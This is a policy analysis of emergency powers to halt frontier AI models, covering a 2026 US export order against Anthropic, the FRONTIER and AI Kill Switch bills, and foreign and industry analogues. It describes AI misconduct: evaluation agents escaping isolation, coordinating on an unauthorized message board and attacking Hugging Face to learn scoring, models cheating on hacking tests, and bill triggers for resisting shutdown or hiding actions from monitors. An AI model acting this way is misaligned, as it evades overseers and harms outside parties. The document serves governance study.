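| Question | The June 2026 order |
|---|---|
| What triggers the power? | On paper, an unacceptable risk of foreign military-intelligence use, or an emerging technology essential to national security; in practice, a reported way round Fable 5's safeguards |
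| Who decides? | The Commerce Secretary, with the president's agreement |
| On what evidence? | Amazon's findings, which officials say the National Security Agency looked at; the government has published none of its own |
| How fast? | At once, about a day after the warning |
| How far does it reach? | Every foreign person on paper, and every user in practice |
| How does it end? | When the Secretary withdraws it |
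| Who reviews it? | Possibly a court, but the only known lawsuit ended before a ruling |

The evidence came from Amazon, which has a stake in the matter as both an investor in Anthropic and a maker of competing models. Kessler told the House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and that the government makes its own assessments of frontier models. When a member asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said that was the job of CAISI, another part of Commerce. A short written finding from CAISI, even a redacted one, would have answered the question better.

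The order's worst defect was that it set no conditions for lifting it. On June 18 four House members, two from each party, asked Lutnick what criteria he would use to lift it and who would decide. They also asked whether he had followed the notice process that the Act requires for controls on emerging technology (*Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). After he withdrew the order, it was still unclear which changes had persuaded him, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

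When the FDA stops a drug trial, it gives the company written reasons, and an SEC trading suspension has a fixed end. Anthropic had no list of problems to fix and no end date, so it had to negotiate. When the order ended, Anthropic promised to expand the government's early access to its most advanced models and to provide staff and computing power for joint research and testing. These commitments may be sensible, and some continued earlier cooperation. But an agency that can keep a product offline indefinitely can demand things that have little to do with the original danger.

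The order also caused problems abroad. Bracy quotes the British politician Al Carns, who said that British hospitals had been piloting the model when a foreign government switched it off. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, told Axios that the abrupt removal showed that the government's decision makers no longer cared about the strategy behind its program for exporting American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026). Rasser argues that sudden shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models, and proposes writing a graduated set of remedies into law.

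### Later releases

While Fable 5 was still offline, two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit its next model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved partners. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called this the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. OpenAI complied on June 26 but objected to making this process the long-term default. CAISI tested the model, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. OpenAI then released the model to the public on July 9.

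Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the administration had given OpenAI a green light. A White House official disputed this, saying "no such permission is required or granted". That was true under the June 2 order, but OpenAI had just seen what could happen to a company that did not do what officials asked. Kessler made the threat fairly plain in July, when he told Congress that developers now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the voluntary process. Like Sarepta when the FDA asked it to stop shipments, OpenAI had no formal decision to appeal.

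In August the White House completed the review procedure that Trump had ordered, but did not publish it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the procedure covers only closed models, whose weights are not published, and does not clearly define which of these count as advanced or dangerous enough to be reviewed. It would limit employees' access to a model during the 30-day review, which could reduce the risks of using the model inside the company. But officials encouraged developers to submit models as close to release as possible, so employees might already have used them for months before the review began. Excluding open models is a serious gap, because nobody can recall weights once they are published.

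Developers delayed some models themselves. In August OpenAI slowed development of Astra because it could not rule out critical hacking abilities. In Axios's *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), a White House official said the company had informed the administration voluntarily. OpenAI released the model in September, at first to a limited set of organizations. On November 30 Anthropic announced a six-week delay of its latest model to strengthen safeguards against unauthorized hacking. In CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026), Amodei said the delay could be longer if the company was not satisfied by January.

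Officials continued to make informal requests. In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from British government testers so that the American review would come first (Reuters, *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers*, 2026). British testers had helped examine Fable 5's safeguards before its launch, so a long delay could deprive developers of a useful second opinion.

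That opinion may become more important. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) said in November that staff at the Commerce Department's testing center, by then called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, were reporting informally to a White House office. Kessler had relied on the center when he told Congress that the government assesses models independently. If the White House both asks developers to hold back a model and directs the people who test it, a developer that disagrees will struggle to get a neutral government assessment.

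## Emergency stop powers written for AI

On July 23, 2026, three weeks after the Commerce Department lifted its order against Anthropic, members of the House of Representatives introduced two bills with emergency powers designed for AI. The FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary restrict a model before it has done any harm, and the AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary shut one down after an incident. Neither has passed. If they are not enacted before this Congress ends in early January 2027, they will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

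Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, sponsored the FRONTIER Act. Most of the bill concerns non-emergency matters, such as national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). The emergency power is in section 8 of the July text, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

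### What would trigger an order

The Secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model if they find that it presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". The bill's definitions break this term into four parts.

- **Size.** A single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or do more than $1 billion of damage to property.
- **Kind.** The model gives help with a biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapon that is not publicly available, or commits a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.
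- **Likelihood.** The risk is "foreseeable and material".
- **Timing.** The risk is "present or impending".

The first two parts are fairly precise, but the last two leave a lot to the Secretary's judgment. For example, if a model can help an amateur make a dangerous virus, but the work would take him a year, it is unclear whether that catastrophe is impending. The judge in the phenformin case accepted that a hazard could be imminent if serious harm was likely before the ordinary proceedings ended, and Congress could write that test into the bill.

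The bill also leaves open whether a model's help with a weapon counts if other models offer the same help. That question mattered in June, when Anthropic argued that eight other models could do what had alarmed officials about Fable 5. Help counts only if it is "not publicly available", which seems to favor a developer making that argument. But a separate exclusion for public information applies only if the information is available from "a source other than a foundation model", the bill's term for a general AI model. Under that clause, it wouldn't help a developer to show that its rivals' models give the same answers. Congress should decide whether availability from other models counts.

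Theft of model weights is another awkward case. The definition of catastrophic risk covers how a developer stores a model, but section 8 lets the Secretary restrict only development, release and internal use. He could probably get round this, because an order can depend on whether "specified safeguards or security measures" are in place. For example, he could forbid the company to use the model until it had secured the remaining copies.

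The Secretary must consult a new Under Secretary for AI Security but doesn't need that official's agreement, so one political appointee could act alone on a forecast. In banking, acting on a forecast of wider panic required votes by two boards. A final order must include a technical assessment only if the Secretary has published methods for making one, so a Secretary who never published any could skip it. The bill should require Commerce to publish these methods by a fixed date.

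Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years would have to hire a licensed "independent verification organization". If that organization concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary. The Secretary could also issue an order against a smaller company that had trained a frontier model, but no auditor would be obliged to warn him.

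### Forty-five days, then ninety

In an emergency, the Secretary would normally begin with a provisional order, which requires only a "preliminary determination" of the risk. He must first give the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless he explains in writing why there is no time. The order binds as soon as the developer receives it.

A provisional order can last at most 45 days, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

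| Date | What must happen by then |
|---|---|
| March 4 | Congress receives a copy |
| March 11 | The developer applies for a hearing, if it wants one |
| April 10 | The Secretary decides the case, if the developer applied on March 11 |
| April 15 | The provisional order lapses, unless a final order has replaced it |
| July 14 | A final order issued on April 15 lapses, unless the Secretary renews it |

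A developer that applies on the first day must receive a decision by March 31. A provisional order also lapses seven days after that decision, so it could last until April 7 at the latest.

If the Secretary never decides the case, the provisional order lapses on April 15. He can issue a final order only while the provisional one is in force, and only after ruling on any application for a hearing. He can't issue a second provisional order unless the facts are materially different, which is close to the rule the Supreme Court imposed on the SEC in the Canadian Javelin case. This procedure is a clear improvement on the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's, which sets no deadline for deciding a challenge.

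A final order requires a written finding that states its factual basis. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it for up to 90 days at a time if he makes a new finding based on the facts at that time. The bill doesn't limit the number of renewals. Even without a renewal, a model could be offline for 135 days. At the pace METR measured in November, the length of the tasks the best models can complete would more than double in that time.

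The bill would correct the worst defect of the June order, which set no conditions for ending it. Under the bill, every order must state the criteria for ending it and, if the developer could remove the danger, what the developer would have to do. The Secretary must lift the order once the developer meets those criteria or the risk is no longer imminent. If the developer asks the Secretary to lift it, he must answer within 14 days.

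An order would also cover modified versions of the model and any later model trained largely on its outputs. Otherwise, a developer could change the model slightly and release it under a new name. The order would bind the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly helps them break it, but nobody could enforce it against strangers who had already downloaded the weights.

### The hearing and the courts

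At the hearing, the Secretary must show that "adequate evidence" supports the order. That would be a fairly low standard if officials read the phrase the way the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does.

The developer would see more of the evidence at this hearing than a nuclear company does, because the Secretary must hand over all the information he relied on. The bill makes no exception to this for classified evidence, although it allows a classified annex in reports to Congress. If the Secretary based an order on intelligence about foreign spies, he could therefore have to either reveal the intelligence or defend the order without it. A judge or hearing officer with a security clearance could review such evidence, but the bill would have to provide for that.

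The hearing's main weakness is that the Secretary, or an officer he picks, decides whether the Secretary was right. No court may review a provisional order until a final order follows. If Commerce takes a model offline for 45 days and then lets the order lapse, no judge will consider whether the evidence was adequate. The public might not see a provisional order either, because the publication requirement covers only final orders, renewals and decisions to lift orders.

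The exception for constitutional claims covers claims that section 8 itself or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. So a company that accepted the law but believed officials were punishing it for its public statements might have to wait for a final order. Anthropic made a similar complaint against the Pentagon this year and won one of its cases.

A short period without court review is defensible in a real emergency, since a judge could otherwise suspend an order before anyone had examined the model, but forty-five days seems too long. Congress could let the federal court in Washington hear challenges after ten days and rule on orders even after they lapse, so officials know someone will check their work.

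Once a final order exists, that court has exclusive jurisdiction. It must set a schedule within ten days of the lawsuit, and the order stays in force meanwhile unless the court suspends it. The court can overturn the order if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

### Penalties and the exclusivity clause

A company that disobeyed an order could owe up to $10 million a day for each violation, or up to $3.65 billion per violation over a year. Anyone who wilfully broke an order could also go to prison for up to ten years.

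The bill would also restrain the government by making Section 8 the only way for any federal official, including the President, to limit a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Any other action on that ground would be unenforceable, and the developer could go to court immediately. This restriction might even apply to informal requests, because it covers "any action" with the purpose or effect of limiting a model's release. A developer that needs the government's goodwill may still prefer not to sue.

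It is less certain that the clause would have stopped the June order. Commerce's letter relied on export law and the danger of foreign military intelligence. The exclusivity clause applies only when catastrophic risk is at least a "substantial part" of the reason, so Anthropic would have had to show what officials were really worried about. If they had feared damage of, say, $200 million, the clause wouldn't have applied, and they could have used export controls, which require no hearing and have no end date, against a danger too small for section 8. The clause would work better if it covered every order that takes a model offline for safety reasons.

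### What Trahan changed in November

On November 19, Trahan published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act and promised that the full text would follow, according to Targeted News Service. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the new version keeps the independent auditors and the government's power to block dangerous models, and sets no binding federal safety standards.

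The largest change is that the revised bill leaves stronger state laws in place. The July text would have stopped states from imposing new duties on AI developers for transparency about catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. The change may have lost the bill Republican support, since Obernolte has not formally signed on to the new version, though Trahan says the two are still talking.

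The change matters less for emergency powers than it seems, because a state stop order did not clearly fall within any of the three areas and the exclusivity clause binds only federal officials. California's 2025 law requires developers to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if somebody could soon die or suffer serious injury, but it doesn't let an official order a model taken offline. If California added that power, a developer could face state and federal orders with different conditions for ending them. A federal law should at least require the two governments to share their evidence.

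### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, wrote the other July bill. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) reports that the bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. The Homeland Security Secretary would act through the department's cybersecurity agency and consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence.

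| | FRONTIER Act (July text) | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides? | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary |
| When? | When a catastrophe is present or impending | After a listed incident |
| What can the order stop? | Training, release and internal use | Release and perhaps internal use, but not training |
| For how long? | Up to 45 days, then 90 days at a time | No limit |
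| First challenge | A hearing, decided within 30 days | An appeal within 48 hours, decided within 5 days |
| Highest civil fine | $10 million per violation per day | $20 million per day |

The bill lists four kinds of incident:

1. a model interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
2. its unintended conduct kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million of damage;
3. it hides its abilities, intentions or actions from a system meant to monitor it or shut it down;
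4. its developer loses control of it.

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming or other structured testing.

A past incident is easier to verify than a forecast, but the Secretary would have to wait for something to go wrong, even if tests showed that a model was about to help someone build a weapon. The developer also has 15 days to report an incident, and most of the emergency could have passed by then.

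The bill's best idea is to require companies to prepare in advance to shut a model down, stop it from answering requests, cut off its users, and suspend particular accounts or patterns of use. A company without these abilities could pay up to $2 million a day, even if there had been no incident. The FRONTIER Act doesn't explicitly require this preparation, so a developer could receive an order and not know how to obey it quickly. Anthropic had a similar problem with nationality checks in June. The bill would also require the Homeland Security Secretary to verify that a company had carried out the order.

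But the bill has no procedure for ending a shutdown. After a failed appeal, the developer would be in the same position as Anthropic was in June. The FRONTIER Act's written exit conditions and time limits would fit into this bill fairly easily.

It applies to models that would cost more than $100 million to train at current computing prices, so a model could lose coverage as prices fall without becoming any safer. It also applies only if the company earns at least $500 million a year from such models and offers one to outsiders. A laboratory that kept its models to itself would not be covered, however powerful they were.

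### The Hugging Face break-in under both bills

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored.

Lieu and Moran cited the break-in when they introduced the Kill Switch Act, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*, but it is uncertain whether the bill would have covered it. No deaths were reported, and nobody is known to have suffered $100 million of damage. The secret message board might count as hiding actions from a monitoring system, but the government would have to show that the agents used it to avoid being watched. Loss of control fits best, since agents that OpenAI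 meant to isolate attacked an outside company.

OpenAI would reply that all this happened during structured testing, since the agents were in an evaluation. Read literally, the exclusion applies and the Secretary can do nothing. The government would answer that the test ended when the agents reached Hugging Face's systems, because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part. That reading fits the exclusion's purpose better, which is presumably to let developers provoke bad behavior safely. A court could still prefer the literal reading, particularly with a fine of $20 million a day at stake. The sponsors could resolve the ambiguity by excluding only events that stay within the test and affect only systems whose owners have agreed to it.

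The FRONTIER Act's trigger does not exclude testing. Developers must report any "critical safety incident", and the definition of that term makes an exception only for a model that deceives its developer in a test designed to bring out deception. The definition lists loss of control separately, with no exception, so OpenAI would have had to report it.

The break-in is also the kind of event an emergency order covers, because it was a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. But it may be too small. The Secretary would have to find that OpenAI's continued use of the model created a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or of $1 billion in damage, and that this risk was present or impending. He could argue that hundreds of agents that attacked a company over a test score might next attack a hospital or a cloud provider. OpenAI could answer that it had stopped the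 evaluation and that the agents were trying to find a scoring method, not to cause destruction.

The Secretary could probably have issued a provisional order in the first days, before anyone knew what the agents were trying to do or whether they had all stopped. A final order would have been much harder to justify unless investigators found the same behavior in OpenAI's ordinary work. The most sensible order would have been a narrow one that barred OpenAI from running large groups of these agents with any route to the internet until an outsider had checked that they were isolated, but let customers keep using the company's products.

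*Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026) reported in August that Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and cosponsor of the bill, was trying to make it deal more directly with containing models because of the break-in. A duty to isolate agents during dangerous tests would apply before anything escaped, and officials could enforce it without predicting a billion-dollar disaster.

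### Stronger bills in the autumn

In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would create a duty of care for AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The bills that followed in December do not override stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable political shift.

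They consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest. It is a discussion draft by two House Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators inside AI companies would test models before internal use or public release. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block one that seemed unacceptably dangerous. CAISI could also limit how fast a company's models gain new abilities and require human oversight of AI research.

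The Secretary would get the power to issue emergency stop orders almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months to start. At the pace METR has measured, the length of task that models can complete would grow 32-fold in that time. During those months, the Secretary would have to decide whether to stop a model without the help of resident evaluators and safety standards. This is still better than delaying the power too, because he could act on warnings from auditors, companies and CAISI's existing tests. Congress could reduce the danger of a mistake by limiting orders to very short periods until the evaluators had started work.

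Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. It would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues write that this would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls that approach a de facto licensing system and points out that outsiders don't know whether the unpublished framework prevents developers from sharing models with foreign governments. Outsiders could at least find the answers to such questions in a published licensing law.

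Under a licensing law, the government can stop a new model by not approving it. It would still need an emergency power like the one in section 8 for models it has already approved, and for those a company uses internally before release.

### Europe and China

The European Commission has had a comparable power since August 2, 2026. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can ask the provider of a general-purpose AI model to comply with the law, reduce a serious risk, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The article uses the word "request", but a provider that refuses can face a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

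The Commission would usually take several steps first. It can demand documents, evaluate the model and hold a "structured dialogue" in which the provider offers to fix the problem, and it can then make that offer binding. The provider normally has at least ten working days to respond before a measure takes effect, but in urgent cases the Commission can act first and hear the provider afterwards.

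Article 93 sets no end date for restrictions and, unlike section 8, has no separate provisional stage. The Act also mainly covers models on the European market, so the Commission would struggle to stop a company from using an unreleased model internally. The Act's gradual steps suit a dispute over safety testing better than an attack already under way.

China can stop AI services under broader rules. Its 2023 measures on generative AI let authorities order a provider to suspend a public service if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the case is serious. The suspension clause sets no time limit. Providers must also act against illegal content and report it. The measures cover many political and social offences as well as dangerous abilities. They exempt research and development that does not offer a service to the public in China, so they leave much the same gap around internal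 use as the European law.

### A ladder of remedies

Proposals have also come from outside Congress. Politico reported on October 16 that Anthropic had drafted a bill, and the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation has published a blueprint. Martijn Rasser proposes combining his graded remedies with a 72-hour review.

Both July bills contain most of the tools for such a ladder. The FRONTIER Act would let the Secretary restrict particular people, uses or means of access. The Kill Switch Act would require companies to be able to suspend single accounts as well as whole systems. In order of severity, the steps might look like this.

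| Step | What stops | When it would be enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Named accounts | A few users have found a way around the safeguards |
| 2 | One function, for everyone | The method is spreading, but a filter can block it |
| 3 | Public access, while approved organizations continue | No filter works, and defenders need the model |
| 4 | All access from outside the company | Approved users have leaked access or been hacked |
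| 5 | Internal use and further training as well | The model itself is evading control |

Seventy-two hours is long enough to check many claims about a model. In June, for example, CAISI could have spent the weekend testing whether other public models found the same software flaws as Fable 5. But 72 hours is probably too short to establish how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon, because the tests may require laboratory work. Officials could then block the model's biological functions at step 2 while the tests continued.

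Officials should be able to skip steps. If a model is copying itself to outside servers, suspending a few accounts first would waste time needed to contain it. But an official who starts at step 4 should have to explain in writing why step 3 would fail. The FRONTIER Act comes close to this by requiring the Secretary to lift any part of an order that the danger no longer justifies. It would be better to require the same judgment when the Secretary issues the order, since a developer that has to apply for relief may wait two weeks for an answer.

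On this ladder, the June order started at step 4, the later list of organizations approved for Mythos 5 was step 3, and Fable 5's new filter was step 2.

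## What the powers have in common and where AI differs

Officials using an emergency power to stop AI systems would face conditions quite unlike those in finance, medicine or nuclear power.

| Power | Trigger | Who decides | Speed | Longest duration | Review | How it ends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market circuit breaker | S&P 500 falls 7%, 13% or 20% | Nobody on the day | Seconds | 15 minutes, or the rest of the day | Exchanges report to the SEC within six months | Trading resumes automatically |
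| SEC suspension of one stock | Public interest and protection of investors | SEC | At once | 10 business days | Federal appeals court | It expires |
| Guarantee of all deposits at a failed bank | The cheapest course would seriously harm the economy | Two boards and the Treasury Secretary | One weekend | Permanent | GAO | Other banks repay the cost |
| Clinical hold | Unreasonable risk, missing information or another listed ground | FDA division director | A phone call | No limit | Appeal within the FDA | The FDA accepts the sponsor's answers |
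| Emergency use authorization | A declared emergency and a product that may be effective | Health Secretary, then the FDA | One day for the first Covid-19 test | No limit | Courts have little room | The Secretary ends the declaration, or the FDA revokes |
| Immediately effective nuclear order | Public health, safety or interest requires it, or the violation was wilful | NRC | At once | No limit | Presiding officer, then the commissioners | The NRC lifts it |
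| Defense Production Act reporting | Information needed for national defense | President, through the Commerce Department | 90 days | As long as the order and the Act last | Courts, but nobody sued | The President revokes the order |
| June 2026 order against Anthropic | Risk of foreign military-intelligence use | Commerce Secretary | At once | No limit (it lasted 18 days) | Possibly a court | The Secretary withdraws it |

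The older stop powers depend on three conditions, none of which fully holds for AI. The regulator must already know a good deal about the activity, the activity must stop when the order arrives, and other people must be able to cope while it is stopped.

### What the government knows beforehand

Stock exchanges see every trade, the NRC has two inspectors at every plant, and the FDA has a file on a new drug before anyone takes it. The nearest American equivalent for AI is CAISI, which learns about models mainly from developers that volunteer them for testing.

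NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced in May 2026 that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI would let CAISI test their models before release. OpenAI and Anthropic have similar agreements. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers often give CAISI versions with safeguards reduced or removed so it can measure what the model itself can do. This access works well for planned tests, but it doesn't show CAISI how a developer uses its models internally.

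CAISI has roughly 30 staff, according to Rasser. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reported that it receives $10 million a year. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, counted about $15 million for fiscal 2026 because it included half of a federal loan, but the loan covered only the two fiscal years that ended in September.

UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, has more than 100 technical staff and £66 million a year, or about $89 million. Its budget is nearly nine times CAISI's annual appropriation, or six times if the loan counts. By 2025 it had tested over 30 frontier systems in two years, according to Longterm Wiki's summary of the institute's own review of that year. In October 2026 the British government promised it another £120 million, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

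The Trump administration asked Congress for $27 million for CAISI in fiscal 2027. IFP estimates that CAISI would need $84 million a year to do everything the administration has assigned it, and $26 million for a minimal version. Representative Jay Obernolte proposed $100 million in the summer but withdrew the amendment. According to FedScoop, he said nobody could yet know exactly what CAISI would need. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* gives a different reason for the withdrawal, a House budget rule that capped the amount at $20 million.

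More money would not be enough for CAISI, because no official or company has to listen to it. A nuclear inspector, by contrast, reports to an agency that can close the plant. According to Transformer, CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model days before the June order, yet its findings had little influence on the decision. UK AISI has no regulatory powers either, but in Transformer's view it has more influence within its government. UK AISI's chief technology officer also advises the prime minister.

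CAISI has also become less visible. Transformer reports that in June the administration stopped it from publishing its assessments of models, and Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) raised the matter with two White House officials. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, the web page for CAISI under its new name, does list an assessment of GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in mid-June. But an emergency regulator also needs to compare American models with one another, and outsiders can no longer check whether CAISI is doing that well.

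The US AI testing agency has had no permanent director since the last one resigned after a few months. In October the administration planned to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). In an office of about 30 people, that could be a serious loss of experience.

Some of what a regulator would need to know is also hard to measure. Two people who calculate the S&P 500 from the same prices will get the same number, but Khan (2026) points out in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that there is no agreed way to measure loss of control, or how far AI is speeding up its own development. On its page, NIST tells CAISI to focus on "demonstrable risks" and gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples, but not loss of control. UK AISI does study loss of control, but even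 its more familiar tests have problems. It found models cheating in all of its evaluations of hacking ability.

Khan analyzes an OpenAI proposal that would require developers to submit models to CAISI before release, but let them go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. She concludes that this requirement is only as strong as CAISI's capacity to keep up. The same is true of an emergency power, because officials who must act within three days will either guess or do nothing if testing takes three weeks.

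Rasser argues that in an emergency, testers would only have to check one specific claim against results from testing the model before release. This approach seems realistic for a claim that someone has bypassed a filter. But it would not help much if a model were suspected of evading control, because the testers would have no reliable earlier measurement for comparison.

### What a stop order can reach

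A reactor stays in one place, and all American exchanges halt a stock together. But an AI model is a file that anyone with access can copy, so the effect of an emergency order depends on where the copies are.

Hosted models, which customers use over the internet, are the easiest to stop. In June Anthropic cut off both of its models worldwide within hours of receiving the letter. If cloud companies also run a model for their own customers, an order should name those companies too.

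An order to stop a developer's internal use of a model is just as easy to obey but much harder to check. Customers notice immediately when a public service stops, but only employees know whether a company has stopped using a model in its own research, and they may badly want to finish the work. Inspectors would need the developer's logs, the cloud company's records of computing use, and a safe way for employees to report a breach. The June order hardly addressed this problem. It restricted only foreign nationals, so under its terms Anthropic's American employees could have continued to use both models.

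Large training runs are difficult to hide from whoever owns the data center, because they occupy thousands of chips for weeks or months. Stopping one does less lasting damage than stopping a drug trial. Developers regularly save the partly trained model and can resume from the last saved copy, so they mainly lose time on expensive chips. An order to stop a run would have to cover those saved copies, or the developer could resume training elsewhere. Officials might also overlook the shorter runs that add skills to a finished model, because those runs use far less computing power.

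A stop order can do little once a model's weights are published. A law could let officials make websites remove the file and cloud companies stop offering the model. But to stop everyone from using it, officials would have to act before publication, and no federal law requires a developer to notify them before publishing.

American officials would have little power over copies abroad. If a thief took the weights to another country, they could give orders only to American companies whose servers the thief was using. For anything else they would need the other government's help, probably within hours. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 countries to reach an agreement on AI in 2027, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A general agreement would help in an emergency only if it also settled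 who contacts whom and how the other government will respond.

Even a perfect shutdown of a hosted model has a limited effect if people can soon download a similar one. UK AISI found that two recent open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at hacking as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025 the gap was six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (2026) gave a similar estimate in October. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Sebastian Raschka (2026) calculated that the gap on general benchmarks was only about three months in early December.

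So if officials stop a closed model because it is dangerously good at hacking, they gain perhaps half a year. Software companies can fix many flaws in that time, especially if they can still use the restricted model to find them. If the model is dangerously good at helping people make biological weapons, half a year may not be enough to prepare a defense. Officials would then have to use the time to keep the next open model from having the same ability, but the two open models that UK AISI tested come from Chinese companies.

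### The cost to customers

Investors can usually wait 15 minutes to trade, and electricity grids keep reserves in case a large power plant stops, but no law requires AI customers to have a reserve.

The June order shows only part of the harm a sudden stop could do. Anthropic had released both models three days earlier, so few organizations could have come to depend on them as the start-up Legion LegalTech had, and most could go back to older models or switch to a competitor's. The same order would do far more damage if hospitals, banks and software companies had used the model for a year.

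Stopping several models at once would also be far more disruptive than stopping one. If officials had accepted in June that eight other models could do what had alarmed them about Fable 5, and had still considered the ability too dangerous, they would have had to restrict all nine to be consistent. Customers would then have lost both Fable 5 and its substitutes.

Officials who expect such damage will hesitate, as the NRC's staff did at Davis-Besse, where a shutdown would have meant losing one power plant's output for a few weeks. A stop is therefore most practical just before or after a model's release. For older models, the government would need to know which essential services rely on which model. Hospitals and utilities could report this once a year, and say when they last tried working with a replacement.

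### Whether a halt mainly helps competitors

The most common economic objection to stop orders is that rivals keep operating. Rasser applies this objection internationally, warning that sudden shutdowns push customers towards Chinese models. American models already cost more than Chinese ones that are less advanced but good enough for many purposes. Chinese firms would also gain more influence over technical standards, and Rasser considers the spread of a country's AI at least as important as having the best model.

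This is plausible, but he gives no figures on how many customers left after the June order. His argument is also mainly about unpredictability. He supports a mandatory 30-day review before release, partly because companies can plan for it, and thinks that passing the review could help American firms win customers abroad. His example is FedRAMP, a federal program that certifies the security of cloud services for use by many agencies, which he says sped up the government's move to the cloud. Foreign buyers might also value an American certificate for AI models, though they would have to trust the agency that issued it.

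A short halt also uses up little of a developer's lead. Eighteen days is roughly a tenth of the four-to-seven-month lead that UK AISI measured in hacking ability. An order under the FRONTIER Act could last 135 days, or more than four months, without renewal. But even then, only one company would have to stop selling one model. It could keep working on its next model unless the order also covered training, and other American developers would be unaffected.

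Wasil and colleagues describe how competition could make a developer take a risk it recognizes. In their scenario, tests show that a new system has dangerous abilities, and the developer doubts its own safeguards. The developer uses the system for research anyway because it fears that a less careful competitor would otherwise build a similar one and overtake it. Ordering a single company to stop would confirm that fear, while an order that applied to every developer with a comparable system would remove much of it, at least within one country.

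Some emergency orders protect a country's lead, such as an order that stops a foreign government from copying a model's weights. The objection is much stronger against an order that keeps a safe copy from paying customers.

China's developers also face restrictions. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) explains that providers of many public AI services must register their models and pass a security assessment before release. These rules deal mostly with content and ordinary security rather than catastrophes, so a Chinese company might well release a model with an ability that American officials had restricted. But the Chinese government has its own reasons to fear a model that helps terrorists or escapes control, and it has begun to plan for AI emergencies.

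### Plans and drills

China's National Emergency Response Plan of February 2025 lists AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases as dangers to monitor and prevent. That September, a national standards committee issued emergency guidelines for companies that offer generative AI. The guidelines sort incidents into ten categories and four levels of severity, and divide the response into prevention, early warning, rescue and recovery. They also recommend automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs.

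Zhang and colleagues think preparation for real catastrophes is still underdeveloped. They want China to make developers decide in advance which dangerous abilities they will test for, and what they will do if a model has one. California already requires developers to publish such policies, and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models contains a similar commitment. The code also gives companies two days to report an incident that seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure, and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach. New York's law of December 2025 allows 72 hours for safety incidents. These deadlines are useful for learning from an accident, but a stop order may be needed within hours.

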